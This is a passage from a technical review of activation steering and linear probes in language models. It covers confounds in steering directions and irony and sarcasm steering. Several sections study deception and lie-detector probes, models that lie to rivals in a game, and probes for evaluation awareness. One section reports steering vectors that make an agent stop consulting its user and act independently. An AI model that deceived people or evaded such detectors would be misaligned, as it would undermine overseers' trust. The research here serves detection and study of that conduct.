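Im and Li compared the rules on Llama 2 7B Chat, using the same pairs, layer and reading position for each. On multiple-choice questions, steering with the mean difference gave the intended answer a higher average probability than the other rules did for all seven behaviours. For refusal, the average probability was 87.5% with the mean difference, 79.2% with the probe and 64.5% with the principal component of the differences.

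This comparison puts the principal component at a disadvantage in two ways. Im and Li's formula doesn't flip the sign of any differences, and they list as a flaw that the component is undefined when all differences are equal. Flipping the sign of every other difference would let it recover the shared difference exactly. They also scaled the component to length 1 and tried multipliers only up to 3, while the mean difference kept its natural length. The component's low scores may partly be due to adding too small a vector.

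The results were less uniform when the model wrote free answers and GPT-4 rated them from 1 to 10. The mean difference had the largest effect for four of the behaviours and the probe for the other three. For corrigibility, the ratings differed by 7.58 points between adding and subtracting the probe's vector, and by 2.28 points for the mean difference.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that removes differences in length by scaling all these vectors to length 1, then chooses the strength separately for each method and concept. It covers 500 concepts, two sizes of Gemma 2 and two layers in each. Every concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive. The detection score is again the chance of ranking a positive text above a negative one. For steering, a judge model rates the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the three ratings combine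 into a score from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Principal component of random pair differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe detects concepts as well as the mean difference but is less than half as effective at steering, as the covariance example would suggest. The principal component is at a disadvantage here too, because Wu and colleagues computed it from random pairs without using the labels. Their positive and negative texts also answer different instructions, so the comparison does not show how well principal components work with closely matched pairs.

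On this evidence, the mean difference is the sensible default. It needs no training, does not depend on the order of the pairs, and was the best or close to the best of the three methods in both studies. However, all of these steering scores are low compared with simply asking the model.

### Choosing the layer and the sign

Researchers usually compute a direction for each layer and then choose which to use. Im and Li found that steering Llama 2 7B Chat improved up to about layer 13 of 32 and worsened after that. They also tried reading and steering at four points within each layer, and the residual stream at the layer's end tended to work best. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, chose layers near the middle of ten models by looking at the steered text. Steering at a poorly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model write nonsense.

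The choice of layer matters less for detecting a concept than for steering. In the smaller Gemma model, the mean difference detected concepts about equally well at layers 10 and 20 (0.948 and 0.946), but its steering score fell from 0.297 to 0.178. This may be because fewer layers remain after layer 20 to act on the change. A layer where a probe or projection works well may therefore be a poor place to steer.

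Researchers also have to choose the sign of a principal component, because u and −u describe the same line. Zou and colleagues use labels for this step. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024), adapted from their repository, chooses the sign separately at each layer. It counts how often the labelled positive has the highest score in its group and how often it has the lowest, and reverses the direction if "lowest" is more common. The mean difference and the probe don't need this step because their formulas already use the labels.

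Small validation sets are risky because a direction can score well on them by chance. In one of their tests, Zou and colleagues used five examples to choose both the layer and the sign. If the examples are pairs, a direction that carries no information about the trait has a 1 in 32 chance of ranking all five correctly. In a model with 32 layers, an average of one layer would then look perfect by luck, or two if either sign is allowed. The examples used to choose the layer and sign should also be separate from those used to report the final accuracy.

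### How far to push

The mean difference has a natural length, because adding it with α = 1 moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. A principal component has length 1 by convention, and the length of a probe's weight vector depends on how long training ran, so α = 1 has no such meaning for either.

The same length can also be a large change at one layer and a small one at another. Activations usually grow longer with depth, because every layer adds to them. A common remedy is to scale the vector v to length 1 and set the strength as a fraction c of the average activation length at that layer:

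h′ = h + c · (average |h|) · v

If activations at one layer have an average length of 50, then c = 0.1 adds a vector of length 5. At a later layer with an average length of 200, the same c adds a vector of length 20.

Wu and colleagues used a different reference value, the largest projection onto the direction anywhere in their detection data. They multiplied it by 14 factors, chose the best factor on half of the test instructions and reported results on the other half. Larger factors always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. At the earlier layers, the concept also became less visible once the factor was too large.

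The natural length of the mean difference has a drawback when someone compares traits. Differences that point in various directions partly cancel, so their average is shorter than they are. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) each have length 2.2, but their mean, (1, 0), has length 1. If a researcher uses α = 1 for every trait, traits whose pairs disagree automatically get a weaker push. (Agreement between pairs also predicts how well steering works, which is a separate matter.)

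### How many pairs

Suppose every difference is the sum of a shared part of length m and random noise of typical length s. Averaging N pairs shrinks the noise to about s/√N. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so the cosine similarity between the computed direction and the shared part is about

1 / √(1 + s² / (N m²))

If the noise in each pair's difference is five times as long as the part shared across pairs, the difference from a single pair has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the shared part. Averaging 5 pairs raises this to 0.41, 25 pairs to 0.71, 100 to 0.89 and 250 to 0.95.

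Braun's measurements on Llama 2 7B Chat are in this range. For each of 36 behaviours, he computed the mean difference from random subsets of 500 multiple-choice pairs and compared it with the vector from all 500. For most behaviours, the similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. He used 250 pairs for his other experiments. These similarities are slightly inflated because each subset was part of the 500 pairs it was compared with.

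Much smaller sets, even the single pair that Turner and colleagues used, can still give a usable direction if the trait has a large effect on the activations, as weddings or love might. For a subtler trait such as irony, a useful check is to compute a direction from each half of the pairs and compare the two, as bamdad did. More pairs reduce only random error. If every ironic text in the set also contains bad news, a thousand pairs will give a stable direction that still mixes irony with bad news.

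### Where zero lies

Projection scores have no natural zero, and a comment in Floyed's code describes scoring as "ultimately comparative". Comparison is enough to choose the most truthful of several answers, but not to decide whether a single remark is ironic or to remove a trait from an activation.

Marshall and colleagues trace the problem to an ambiguity in the word "linear". A linear function of an activation is zero at the origin, where every entry is zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, so its zero can lie elsewhere. Treating a projection of zero as "no trait" assumes that the origin is a neutral state, but typical activations are often far from the origin, and the usual level of a behaviour is rarely zero.

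Their solution is to measure from a reference point. With r for the mean difference and μ⁻ for the average negative activation, the score becomes

score = r · (h − μ⁻) / |r|²

which is 0 at the average negative and 1 at the average positive. In the earlier example, the sincere text had the activation (2, 2) and the ironic one (5, 6), so r = (3, 4) and |r|² = 25. The new text at (6, 3) scores (4×3 + 1×4) / 25 = 0.64, or 64% of the way from sincere to ironic. The text at (4, −2) scores −0.4, which is beyond the sincere example on the far side from irony.

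The reference point also changes steering. A common way of removing a trait is to delete the activation's component along r, which sets the plain projection to 0. But the sincere text has a projection of 2.8, so deletion pushes every text well past sincerity. Marshall and colleagues instead replace the component with that of the average negative and then add the desired amount of the trait:

h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(μ⁻) + αr

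where proj means the component along r. With α = 0 every activation gets the projection of the average sincere text, 2.8, and with α = 1 it gets that of the average ironic text, 7.8, wherever it started. Adding r without this replacement would raise 6 to 11 and 0.8 to 5.8, overshooting in one case and falling short in the other. It would thus push an already ironic text too far, a problem that may also lie behind the losses Im and Li found on questions the model already answered as intended.

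Marshall and colleagues tested this on refusal, using harmful and harmless requests. When they simply added r to Llama 3 8B's activations, whether the model refused still depended partly on the request. With the affine version, it depended much more on α. But the two kinds of request gave almost the same results only at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, somewhat outside the intended range of 0 to 1. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, deleting the component produced gibberish, while the affine version with α = 0 produced coherent text.

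The affine score still depends on which examples are used to set its zero. Braun sets zero halfway between the two averages, so the average negative example scores −1 and the average positive example scores 1. On that scale, a text 30% of the way from the sincere average to the ironic average scores −0.4. If the sincere average were 0 and the ironic average 1, the same text would score 0.3. A cut-off at zero would therefore classify it as sincere on the first scale and ironic on the second.

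For traits with an opposite, the midpoint can be a more natural place to measure from. In the earlier approval example, the approving reply was at (1, 1), the disapproving one at (−1, 1) and the neutral one at (0, 0). The neutral reply scores 0.5 when measured from the disapproving reply, as if it were half approving, but 0 when measured from the midpoint.

The best cut-off for detection also depends on how common the trait is. Wu and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximised the F1 score, which is high only if the detector finds most positive texts and raises few false alarms. With equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the mean difference reached F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.93 across the four layers they tested. When they added 3,600 negative texts, so that about 1% of the texts were positive, the best scores fell to between 0.71 and 0.79. The directions were the same in both tests,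 but the second test had many more negative texts that could score above the cut-off.

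## What else can enter the direction

A direction captures every consistent difference between the two sides of the pairs, no matter how many pairs are used. Besides the trait, these differences can include punctuation, topic or the wording of an instruction. Even a modest imbalance in such a confound matters if the confound strongly affects the activations.

### How a confound enters the mean difference

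Suppose that a text's activation is a sum of four terms:

h = b + t·u + c·w + noise

The baseline b is the same for all texts. The number t is 1 for ironic texts and 0 for literal ones, and u is the shift due to irony. The number c is 1 for texts with an exclamation mark and 0 for those without, and w is the shift due to the mark.

Let p⁺ be the fraction of ironic texts with an exclamation mark and p⁻ the fraction of literal texts with one. With enough texts for the noise to average out, the ironic average is b + u + p⁺w and the literal average is b + p⁻w. The mean difference is therefore

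v = u + (p⁺ − p⁻)w

The baseline always cancels. The confound cancels only if it is equally common on both sides, and otherwise enters in proportion to the gap.

For example, let u = (2, 0) and w = (0, 3), so that the two shifts are perpendicular, and let exclamation marks appear in 70% of the ironic texts and 20% of the literal ones. Then v = (2, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 3) = (2, 1.5), which has length 2.5 and a cosine similarity of 2/2.5 = 0.8 with the true irony direction. Measured from the baseline, the four possible kinds of text get these scores:

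| Text | Shift from baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal, no exclamation mark | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Ironic, no exclamation mark | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| Literal, exclamation mark | (0, 3) | 1.8 |
| Ironic, exclamation mark | (2, 3) | 3.4 |

In this example, a literal text with an exclamation mark scores as more ironic than an ironic text without one. If irony shifts activations by u and the mark shifts them by w, and the two shifts are perpendicular, this happens whenever (p⁺ − p⁻)|w|² is greater than |u|², where p⁺ and p⁻ are the fractions of ironic and literal prompts that contain the mark. Here the two values are 4.5 and 4. If the mark shifted activations by 6 instead of 3, a gap between p⁺ and p⁻ of just over 11 percentage points would be enough.

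Testing v on more texts from the same collection would not expose the problem. The detection score in the *AXBENCH* comparison is usually called AUROC, and guessing gives 0.5. Ignoring noise, v has an AUROC of 0.94 on texts with the original proportions of exclamation marks. The AUROC falls to 0.75 if half the ironic texts and half the literal ones have a mark, and to 0.44, worse than guessing, if 20% of the ironic texts and 70% of the literal ones do.

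Steering with v has a side effect too. Every full shift towards irony brings half of an exclamation mark's shift with it.

A probe can do better than the mean difference here, because exclamation marks also vary within each side and a classifier gives less weight to features that vary in this way. If the noise has a variance of 1 in both numbers, linear discriminant analysis gives a direction of about (2, 0.56), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the irony shift. But if every ironic text has an exclamation mark and no literal text does, both methods give (2, 3), and no method could separate the mark from the irony using this data alone.

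### Surface tokens and length

Tokens other than exclamation marks can distinguish the two sides. Ironic remarks often contain words of praise, and approving replies often begin with "yes". In multiple-choice pairs, the answer letter can distinguish the sides and can also bias steering.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of how much a meaningless word can matter. They made a pair of prompts from each film review, one claiming that its sentiment was positive and the other that it was negative. They then looked for structure in the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, without using labels, for example with principal component analysis. On ordinary prompts, this separated positive reviews from negative ones. When they ended a random half of the prompts with "Banana" and the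 rest with "Shed", accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and the main component separated the prompts by their last word instead.

These words were equally common with positive and negative reviews, so they should not affect a mean difference computed with the correct labels. A classifier trained with labels still worked. But the result shows a limit of the additive formula. Both texts in a pair ended with the same word, so an additive effect would have cancelled within the pair. The word evidently also changed the difference between "positive" and "negative".

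The confounding token can also be one that the model is about to write. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which answered "entailment" to every logic question in their test, even when the right answer was "contradiction". They built a steering vector by subtracting the average activations of failed answers from those of successful ones. Success and failure coincided with different labels, so the vector mostly captured the label. Adding it only on the kinds of question the model had failed raised accuracy there to 100%. On questions where accuracy was already 99.6%, adding the vector reduced it to 40.4%, because the model now wrote "contradiction" there too. Using a principal component instead of the mean difference raised this only to 44.2%. An approval vector built from replies that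 all begin with "Yes" could likewise make only "Yes" more likely.

The two sides of a pair can also differ in length, which is harder to notice. An ironic remark needs a situation to clash with, which a literal one doesn't, and people who disapprove of a plan tend to give more reasons than people who approve. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) compared test questions, with a median length of 248 characters, to ordinary chatbot requests, with a median of 113. Devbunova corrected for this by sampling the ordinary requests to match the length distribution of the test questions.

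### Topic, genre and register

Ironic tweets may be about late trains and bad weather more often than sincere ones are, and people approve of savings plans more often than of gambling. A direction computed from such examples partly represents the topic.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how much a topic imbalance harms steering vectors. For ten concepts, they compared training sets that had the natural mix of topics with sets of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. They computed each vector as the concept's average activation minus the mean of these averages across all the concepts. With the skewed sets, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so their similarity with a concept direction perpendicular to it could be at most 0.53. The steering score fell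 from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Genre causes similar trouble if the ironic examples come from social media and the literal ones from news reports. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish test questions from real user requests. The test questions had a fixed layout, such as multiple choice with four options, while the requests were free text. When Devbunova had real requests rewritten in the test layout, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Given a set of conversational test prompts, it classified none of them as tests.

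Register (the formality of the language) had almost no effect in the same experiment. The probe still classified requests as real nearly every time when they were rewritten in an academic tone with the same layout. This is consistent with the formula, in which a property's contribution depends on both its imbalance and the size of its shift. The probe's score may therefore depend mostly on a difference that readers would consider trivial, and hardly at all on one they would find obvious.

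### Instructions and speakers

The two prompts in a role-prompt pair give the model different instructions, and that difference can enter the direction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains a deception detector on prompts like those Zou and colleagues used for honesty, with the same statement after both instructions. It omits the last five tokens so that the probe can't use the truth of the statement. The probe can therefore separate the two sides only through the effect of the instruction. An irony direction built this way would separate prompts that ask for irony from prompts that ask for sincerity, whether or not the remark that follows is ironic.

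A model doesn't always do what it is told. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) includes test data in which the correct answer breaks an instruction and the wrong answer follows it. In one set, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong answer as "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong answers as more truthful. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.03 to 0.39, and the probe built with Zou and colleagues' honesty instructions scored 0.07. The exception scored 0.96 on this test but 0.00 on another in the set. Most of these probes therefore tracked obedience more than truth when the two conflicted.

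A direction meant to capture the model's approval may also pick up other people's approval, such as Alice's in "Alice approves of your plan". Farquhar and colleagues added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random to film reviews. Their methods, which used no labels, then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They point out that the methods may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

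A subtler version of the experiment used a different task, naming the topic of a text. The examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. With one of the methods, almost half the training runs produced a classifier that predicted Alice's answer for companies, although the runs differed only in their random starting values. Principal component analysis remained accurate.

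More recent probes vary in how far they follow a character's beliefs. In one test, von Klinski and colleagues instruct the model to play a character such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. Four of the earlier probes separated true from false answers almost perfectly despite the character's belief, and four others had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.79.

### Correlated traits

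Some confounds are themselves traits. Approving replies are usually warmer than disapproving ones, so an approval direction probably contains positive sentiment. Approval can also mean either agreement or praise. For irony, the four weather texts control for the two most obvious correlates, positive wording and bad news.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction for an image generator, computed from prompts such as one for a young woman and one for an old man. Moving along this direction changed the person's gender as well as their age.

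In text, one has to examine the vector itself to find the other traits. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues did this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026). They matched each positive activation with a similar negative one and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences between them. They then steered the model with each resulting direction and had a second model describe how the answers changed.

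One of the decomposed vectors came from subtracting the safe responses in a dataset from the most unsafe ones. It contained directions for rejecting requests, which is nearly the opposite of what its name suggests. A plausible reason is that the unsafe responses also answer more dangerous requests, which models usually refuse.

### What many directions have in common

Vectors for different traits can also have the same main effect. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) wrote contrastive prompts for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk and deference to the user. For each trait, Yap trained a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder and converted its weights into a steering vector for Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The model then worked on 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web,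 handle files or ask the user for help.

At strength 2, all five vectors, including the deference vector, made the model less likely to ask the user questions. With the autonomy vector, questions to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per task, while other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly control a single agency axis, from deferring to the user to acting independently.

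This axis is a pattern in behaviour, not a component that the vectors share. The vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a highest cosine similarity of 0.086, although most come from different layers, which makes them hard to compare. Part of the pattern may come from the scoring. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, even if it did nothing. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on this measure, but at the strength that produced those effects, they mostly suppressed tool use. The other three vectors are stronger evidence for a shared axis because they also increased the number of other tool calls.

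In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on examples of a different trait, and measured how the average activation on 50 neutral prompts shifted from the original model's. One shared axis accounted for about half of each shift's length (52% at the layer they studied). All 276 cosine similarities between pairs of shifts were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84, so no two shifts pointed in opposite directions.

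The formula for the mean difference explains the shared axis. Every copy has been fine-tuned and the original model has not, so fine-tuning is a confound with p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, and each direction includes the whole shift it causes. Subtracting one fine-tuned copy from another would cancel that shift. Prompt pairs have the same flaw if only the positive prompts contain an extra instruction, as in the set by Davarmanesh and colleagues.

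An analysis of the models' behaviour placed some traits at opposite ends, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. Even after the shared axis was removed, the vectors for these traits were no closer to opposite than those for random pairs. However, these traits have opposing effects without being direct opposites like approval and disapproval. The vectors also represent shifts caused by training, so the result is only indirect evidence about contrastive prompts.

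*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports an even larger overlap, this time between contrastive vectors for different kinds of error in medical answers. On average, 88% of each vector lay along one direction that separates incorrect from correct answers. Much of this overlap comes from the design, because every vector contrasts wrong answers with right ones, and the shared part was still 63% when the error types were shuffled at random. Steering with the shared direction reduced accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

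### Balancing and varying the examples

The most direct remedy is to make the confound equally common on both sides, which sets p⁺ − p⁻ to zero. Devbunova did this by adding the two combinations missing from the training data, real requests in the test layout and tests in conversational form. The probe then mistook 7.2% of reformatted requests for tests, down from 94.5%, and recognised every conversational test. This last result may overstate the probe's accuracy, because the conversational tests were the opening lines of dialogues from a single dataset, and the probe could have learned that dataset's style.

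Balancing is essential when a confound matches the trait perfectly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which a model should report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true number and the number the model should report are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could represent either. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game and found that such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, almost a perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but it also had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come from the balancing alone.

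Some probes trained on allies alone behaved differently. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the number was, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that were perfect on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. When two properties always occur together in the training data, high accuracy on similar data cannot show which one a probe has learned.

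The same design would separate irony from the instruction to be ironic. It takes four kinds of example:

| | Ironic remark | Sincere remark |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be ironic | positive | negative |
| Told to be sincere | positive | negative |

The label depends only on the remark, and each instruction appears equally often with each label. Von Klinski and colleagues included similar questions in their own lie detector, in which an instruction to give the wrong answer is followed by either the right or the wrong answer. The detector's AUROC was 1.000 on the test with square brackets.

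Researchers can balance only the properties they have thought of and can separate from the trait. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 prompt pairs that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. A direction built from them could still represent words such as "benchmark" rather than the broader idea of being tested.

Small sets also leave chance differences between the two sides in any property the pairs are not matched on. If each text has a 50% chance of having some property, its frequency typically differs between the sides by about 18 percentage points with 16 texts per side, and by about 4.5 points with 250.

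Varying the template helps with confounds that differ between templates. If the templates add shifts of equal length in unrelated directions, the averaged shift shrinks with the square root of the number of templates, so four templates halve the contamination and sixteen reduce it to a quarter. Averaging does not shrink a feature that all the templates share, such as an explicit request for irony.

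Jayabahu took variation further by assigning two new letters to the answers in every trial, so that no letter consistently marked the true answer. A single template, by contrast, can be an arbitrary choice with large effects. Farquhar and colleagues found that their label-free methods were more accurate on a set of difficult questions when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret them literally, although the questions and answers were the same.

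### Removing a confound afterwards

If a researcher has measured the confound's direction separately, the vector's component along it can go:

v′ = v − (v · ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. In the exclamation-mark example, this turns (2, 1.5) into (2, 0), which is exactly the irony shift. When Xenos and colleagues removed the topic direction from their skewed vectors, the steering score recovered from 0.306 to 0.583, slightly above the 0.565 for the uncorrected vectors from balanced data. They needed topic labels to do it.

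Removing the confound can make the estimated direction less accurate if the trait and the confound overlap. Suppose the exclamation mark's shift is (1.8, 2.4), which still has length 3 but points partly towards irony. With the same frequencies as before, the mean difference is (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1.8, 2.4) = (2.9, 1.2), and its cosine similarity with irony is 0.92. Removing the component along the confound leaves (1.28, −0.96), which lowers the cosine similarity to 0.80.

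This improves the vector for reading, because exclamation marks no longer change the score. It may not help with steering, because adding the new vector, u − 0.4w, also pushes the activations away from exclamation marks. Approval and positive sentiment probably overlap in this way, and an approval vector with all the sentiment removed might produce cold or grudging approval.

Other methods try to clean a vector without measuring a confound. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) split activations into a sparse autoencoder's features, kept only those that differed most between the two sides, and then computed the mean difference as usual. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards sycophancy with the unfiltered vector raised the share of sycophantic answers by 16 percentage points. The filtered vector raised it by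 20 to 26 points, depending on how many features they kept. For refusal, filtering reduced the gain from 34 points to between 26 and 32. They used 50 test prompts per trait, so the smallest of these changes amount to only one or two prompts.

This filter is suited to removing random noise. A strong confound passes through it because, by definition, the confound differs between the two sides. In the exclamation-mark example, the gap is 2 for irony and 1.5 for the mark, so the filter would probably keep both.

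Xenos and colleagues instead use texts about many other concepts to estimate what is irrelevant. Their method keeps the directions along which the target concept's activations stand out more than the other concepts' do, and drops the rest of the vector. On the skewed sets, this reduced the vector's cosine similarity with the topic from 0.849 to 0.071 and gave a steering score of 0.543, without topic labels. The method depends on the confound also appearing in the other concepts' texts. If exclamation marks occurred only in the ironic texts, they would remain part of the irony vector.

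Hiramatsu and colleagues split their "unsafe" vector into parts and removed the rejection directions, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended. With this method, a person still has to decide which parts belong to the trait. That is not always obvious, since exaggerated praise could be a confound or one of the ways people express irony.

### Reversing the confound in the test data

Even when the training data cannot exclude a confound, making it more common on the negative side of the test data can reveal it, as in the example where the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.44. This is a stricter test than balancing the confound across both sides, because the trait and the confound push the score in opposite directions.

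In their persona experiments, von Klinski and colleagues collected false answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther, and true answers from the same models in their normal role. Most earlier probes separated the two well on Llama 3.3 70B. But only the false answers came with the character's instructions, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. The researchers then placed both answers after the flat-earther's instructions, so that the true answer was out of character. The AUROC of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The AUROC of their own probe barely changed, from 0.980 to 0.976.

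Passing such tests rules out only the confounds they reverse. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on von Klinski and colleagues' three confound tests, which covered obedience, the character's beliefs and how likely the model was to give each answer. But when both answers were given under the character's instructions, its AUROC was 0.171, and the researchers suspect a confound they have not yet identified.

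## Irony, sarcasm and other matters of tone

To build or balance a set of pairs, researchers need to know which texts have the trait. This is difficult for irony because the same words can be ironic or sincere, as in the weather texts.

### What counts as ironic

Dictionaries define irony as saying the opposite of what one means. *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (Zeng and Li, 2022) describes theories that loosen this definition. In one, by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, an ironic speaker echoes a thought that someone else has had, or might have, while tacitly rejecting it. Someone who says "What lovely weather" in a storm could be echoing the forecast. Most hand-made irony pairs swap praise for blame, but on this view irony does not require that swap.

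Zeng and Li also distinguish verbal irony, a kind of remark, from situational irony, a kind of event, such as a lifeguard having to be saved from drowning. A newspaper can report the rescue sincerely, and a dataset may still label the report as ironic.

Most linguists treat sarcasm as a hostile form of irony, meant to hurt or ridicule someone. The boundary is vague, and most computational researchers use the two words interchangeably. A direction for sarcasm would have to capture both the hostility and the irony, without responding to plain insults.

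Ironic remarks also often contain certain words, such as "thank", "happy" and "interesting", and "would love" is often a sign of irony. A direction could pick up these markers and miss the clash between the remark and the situation. Research that Zeng and Li cite found that the most important markers differ between Twitter and Reddit, so a direction that relied on them might work on one site and fail on the other.

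### Who decides

Most irony datasets consist of posts that researchers found by searching for keywords or for hashtags such as #irony and #sarcasm. The hashtags are unreliable labels. In the worst case Zeng and Li report, trained linguists judged only 16% of the tweets tagged #sarcasm to be unambiguously sarcastic.

Another problem is that readers' labels may not match what the author meant. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) separates intended from perceived sarcasm, which can differ when author and audience have different backgrounds. For *iSarcasm* (2019), people labelled their own tweets, and crowd workers then labelled the same tweets without seeing those labels. The crowd workers' labels matched the authors' with an F-score of only 0.616. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) recounts that earlier detectors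 trained on readers' labels fell from an F-score of 0.75 to 0.33 when the test labels came from authors.

A sarcasm direction also depends on whether the labels come from readers or authors. If they come from readers, the direction can at best represent text that sounds sarcastic. If they come from authors, some of the positive examples may contain no sign of sarcasm that a reader or a language model could recognise.

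### Steering towards figures of speech

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, tested directions for irony, sarcasm, metaphor and idiom in four models and six languages. For each language and figure of speech, they took up to 500 texts that people had labelled as examples of that figure, and an equal number of literal image captions in the same language. They computed the mean difference between the two sets at the last token and scaled it to length 1. They had no suitable sarcasm data for Spanish or German, which left 22 directions per model.

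To test a direction, they gave the model a new caption and asked it to continue the sentence, without mentioning style. They added the direction at every token of the prompt, in one layer. The added vector was as long as an average activation at that layer, which made the addition ten times as strong as in the earlier example with c = 0.1. A judge model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, decided whether each continuation contained the intended figure. A person labelled 800 of the continuations without seeing the judge's answers, and agreed with the judge on 93.5%.

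Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with random directions of the same length. These mostly left the rates close to their unsteered level, so disturbing the model is not enough to produce figures of speech. Averaged over the figures, the real directions beat both the unsteered model and the random directions in all 24 combinations of model and language. The separate results are less even:

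| Figure | Model-language combinations with a significant gain | Qwen3-8B in English, unsteered | Qwen3-8B in English, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 21 of 24 (88%) | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| Idiom | 20 of 24 (83%) | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| Irony | 14 of 24 (58%) | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Sarcasm | 6 of 16 (38%) | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Each rate for Qwen3-8B comes from 500 captions, so steering raised the number of ironic continuations from 1 to 14 and left the number of sarcastic ones at 2.

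The larger Qwen3-32B responded much more strongly. Its irony rate rose by 10.4 percentage points in English and 29.4 in German, but only 1.8 in Chinese. Its sarcasm rate rose by 7.6 points in English and 9.8 in Italian. Llama-3.1-8B's irony rate changed by no more than 3.6 points in any language. Size may explain the difference between the two Qwen models, since they come from the same family, but two models are too few to tell.

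Steering Qwen3-8B more strongly did not help it produce sarcasm. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths on 100 English captions, and the sarcasm rate stayed at 0% or 1%. At 1.5 times the usual strength, 72% of the continuations that received a coherence score were mostly or wholly incoherent. The choice of layer may be part of the problem. Liu and colleagues chose one layer per model for all four figures of speech, based on the overall rate, and metaphor probably had the most influence on that choice because it responds much more to steering than the others do.

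The task also gives the models little opportunity for irony. A caption about a kitchen lends itself to more description, which can easily include a metaphor, but it has no speaker and little to be ironic about. The models could produce the figures of speech when asked. Qwen3-8B used the intended figure in 62.5% of its English continuations when explicitly instructed to, averaged over the four figures, compared with 21.9% under steering.

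Steering also lowered Qwen3-8B's average coherence from 3.77 to 3.02 on a scale from 0 to 4. Some of the extra figures of speech therefore appeared in incoherent text, but most did not. The share of continuations that had the intended figure and were at least partly coherent still rose, from 7.9% to 17.1%.

### Directions from another language

Liu and colleagues then used directions from one language to steer text in another. In one example, they added a direction from Chinese irony while Ministral-3-8B continued an English caption about a woman on the phone. In the steered text, a speaker says it is "great" that the whole office can now hear the call.

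Across 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure of speech, the average rate rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. The rate rose significantly in 233 combinations and fell significantly in 6. Metaphor accounts for about 61% of the total gain. The irony rate rose from 2.6% to 7.7% on average, with significant gains in 58 of 120 comparisons. The sarcasm rate rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, with significant gains in 10 of 48.

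Directions extracted from a language can work well in other languages even if that language is hard to steer. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali directions raised the rate of the intended figure in other languages by 18.9 points on average, while directions from other languages lowered it in Bengali by 0.6 points. A likely cause is the model's limited ability to write figuratively in Bengali. Even with an explicit instruction, Qwen3-8B produced the intended figure in only 20.8% of Bengali continuations, while Ministral-3-8B produced it in 61.1% and also responded better to steering. Steering can therefore fail because of limits on what the model can write, even when the direction is good.

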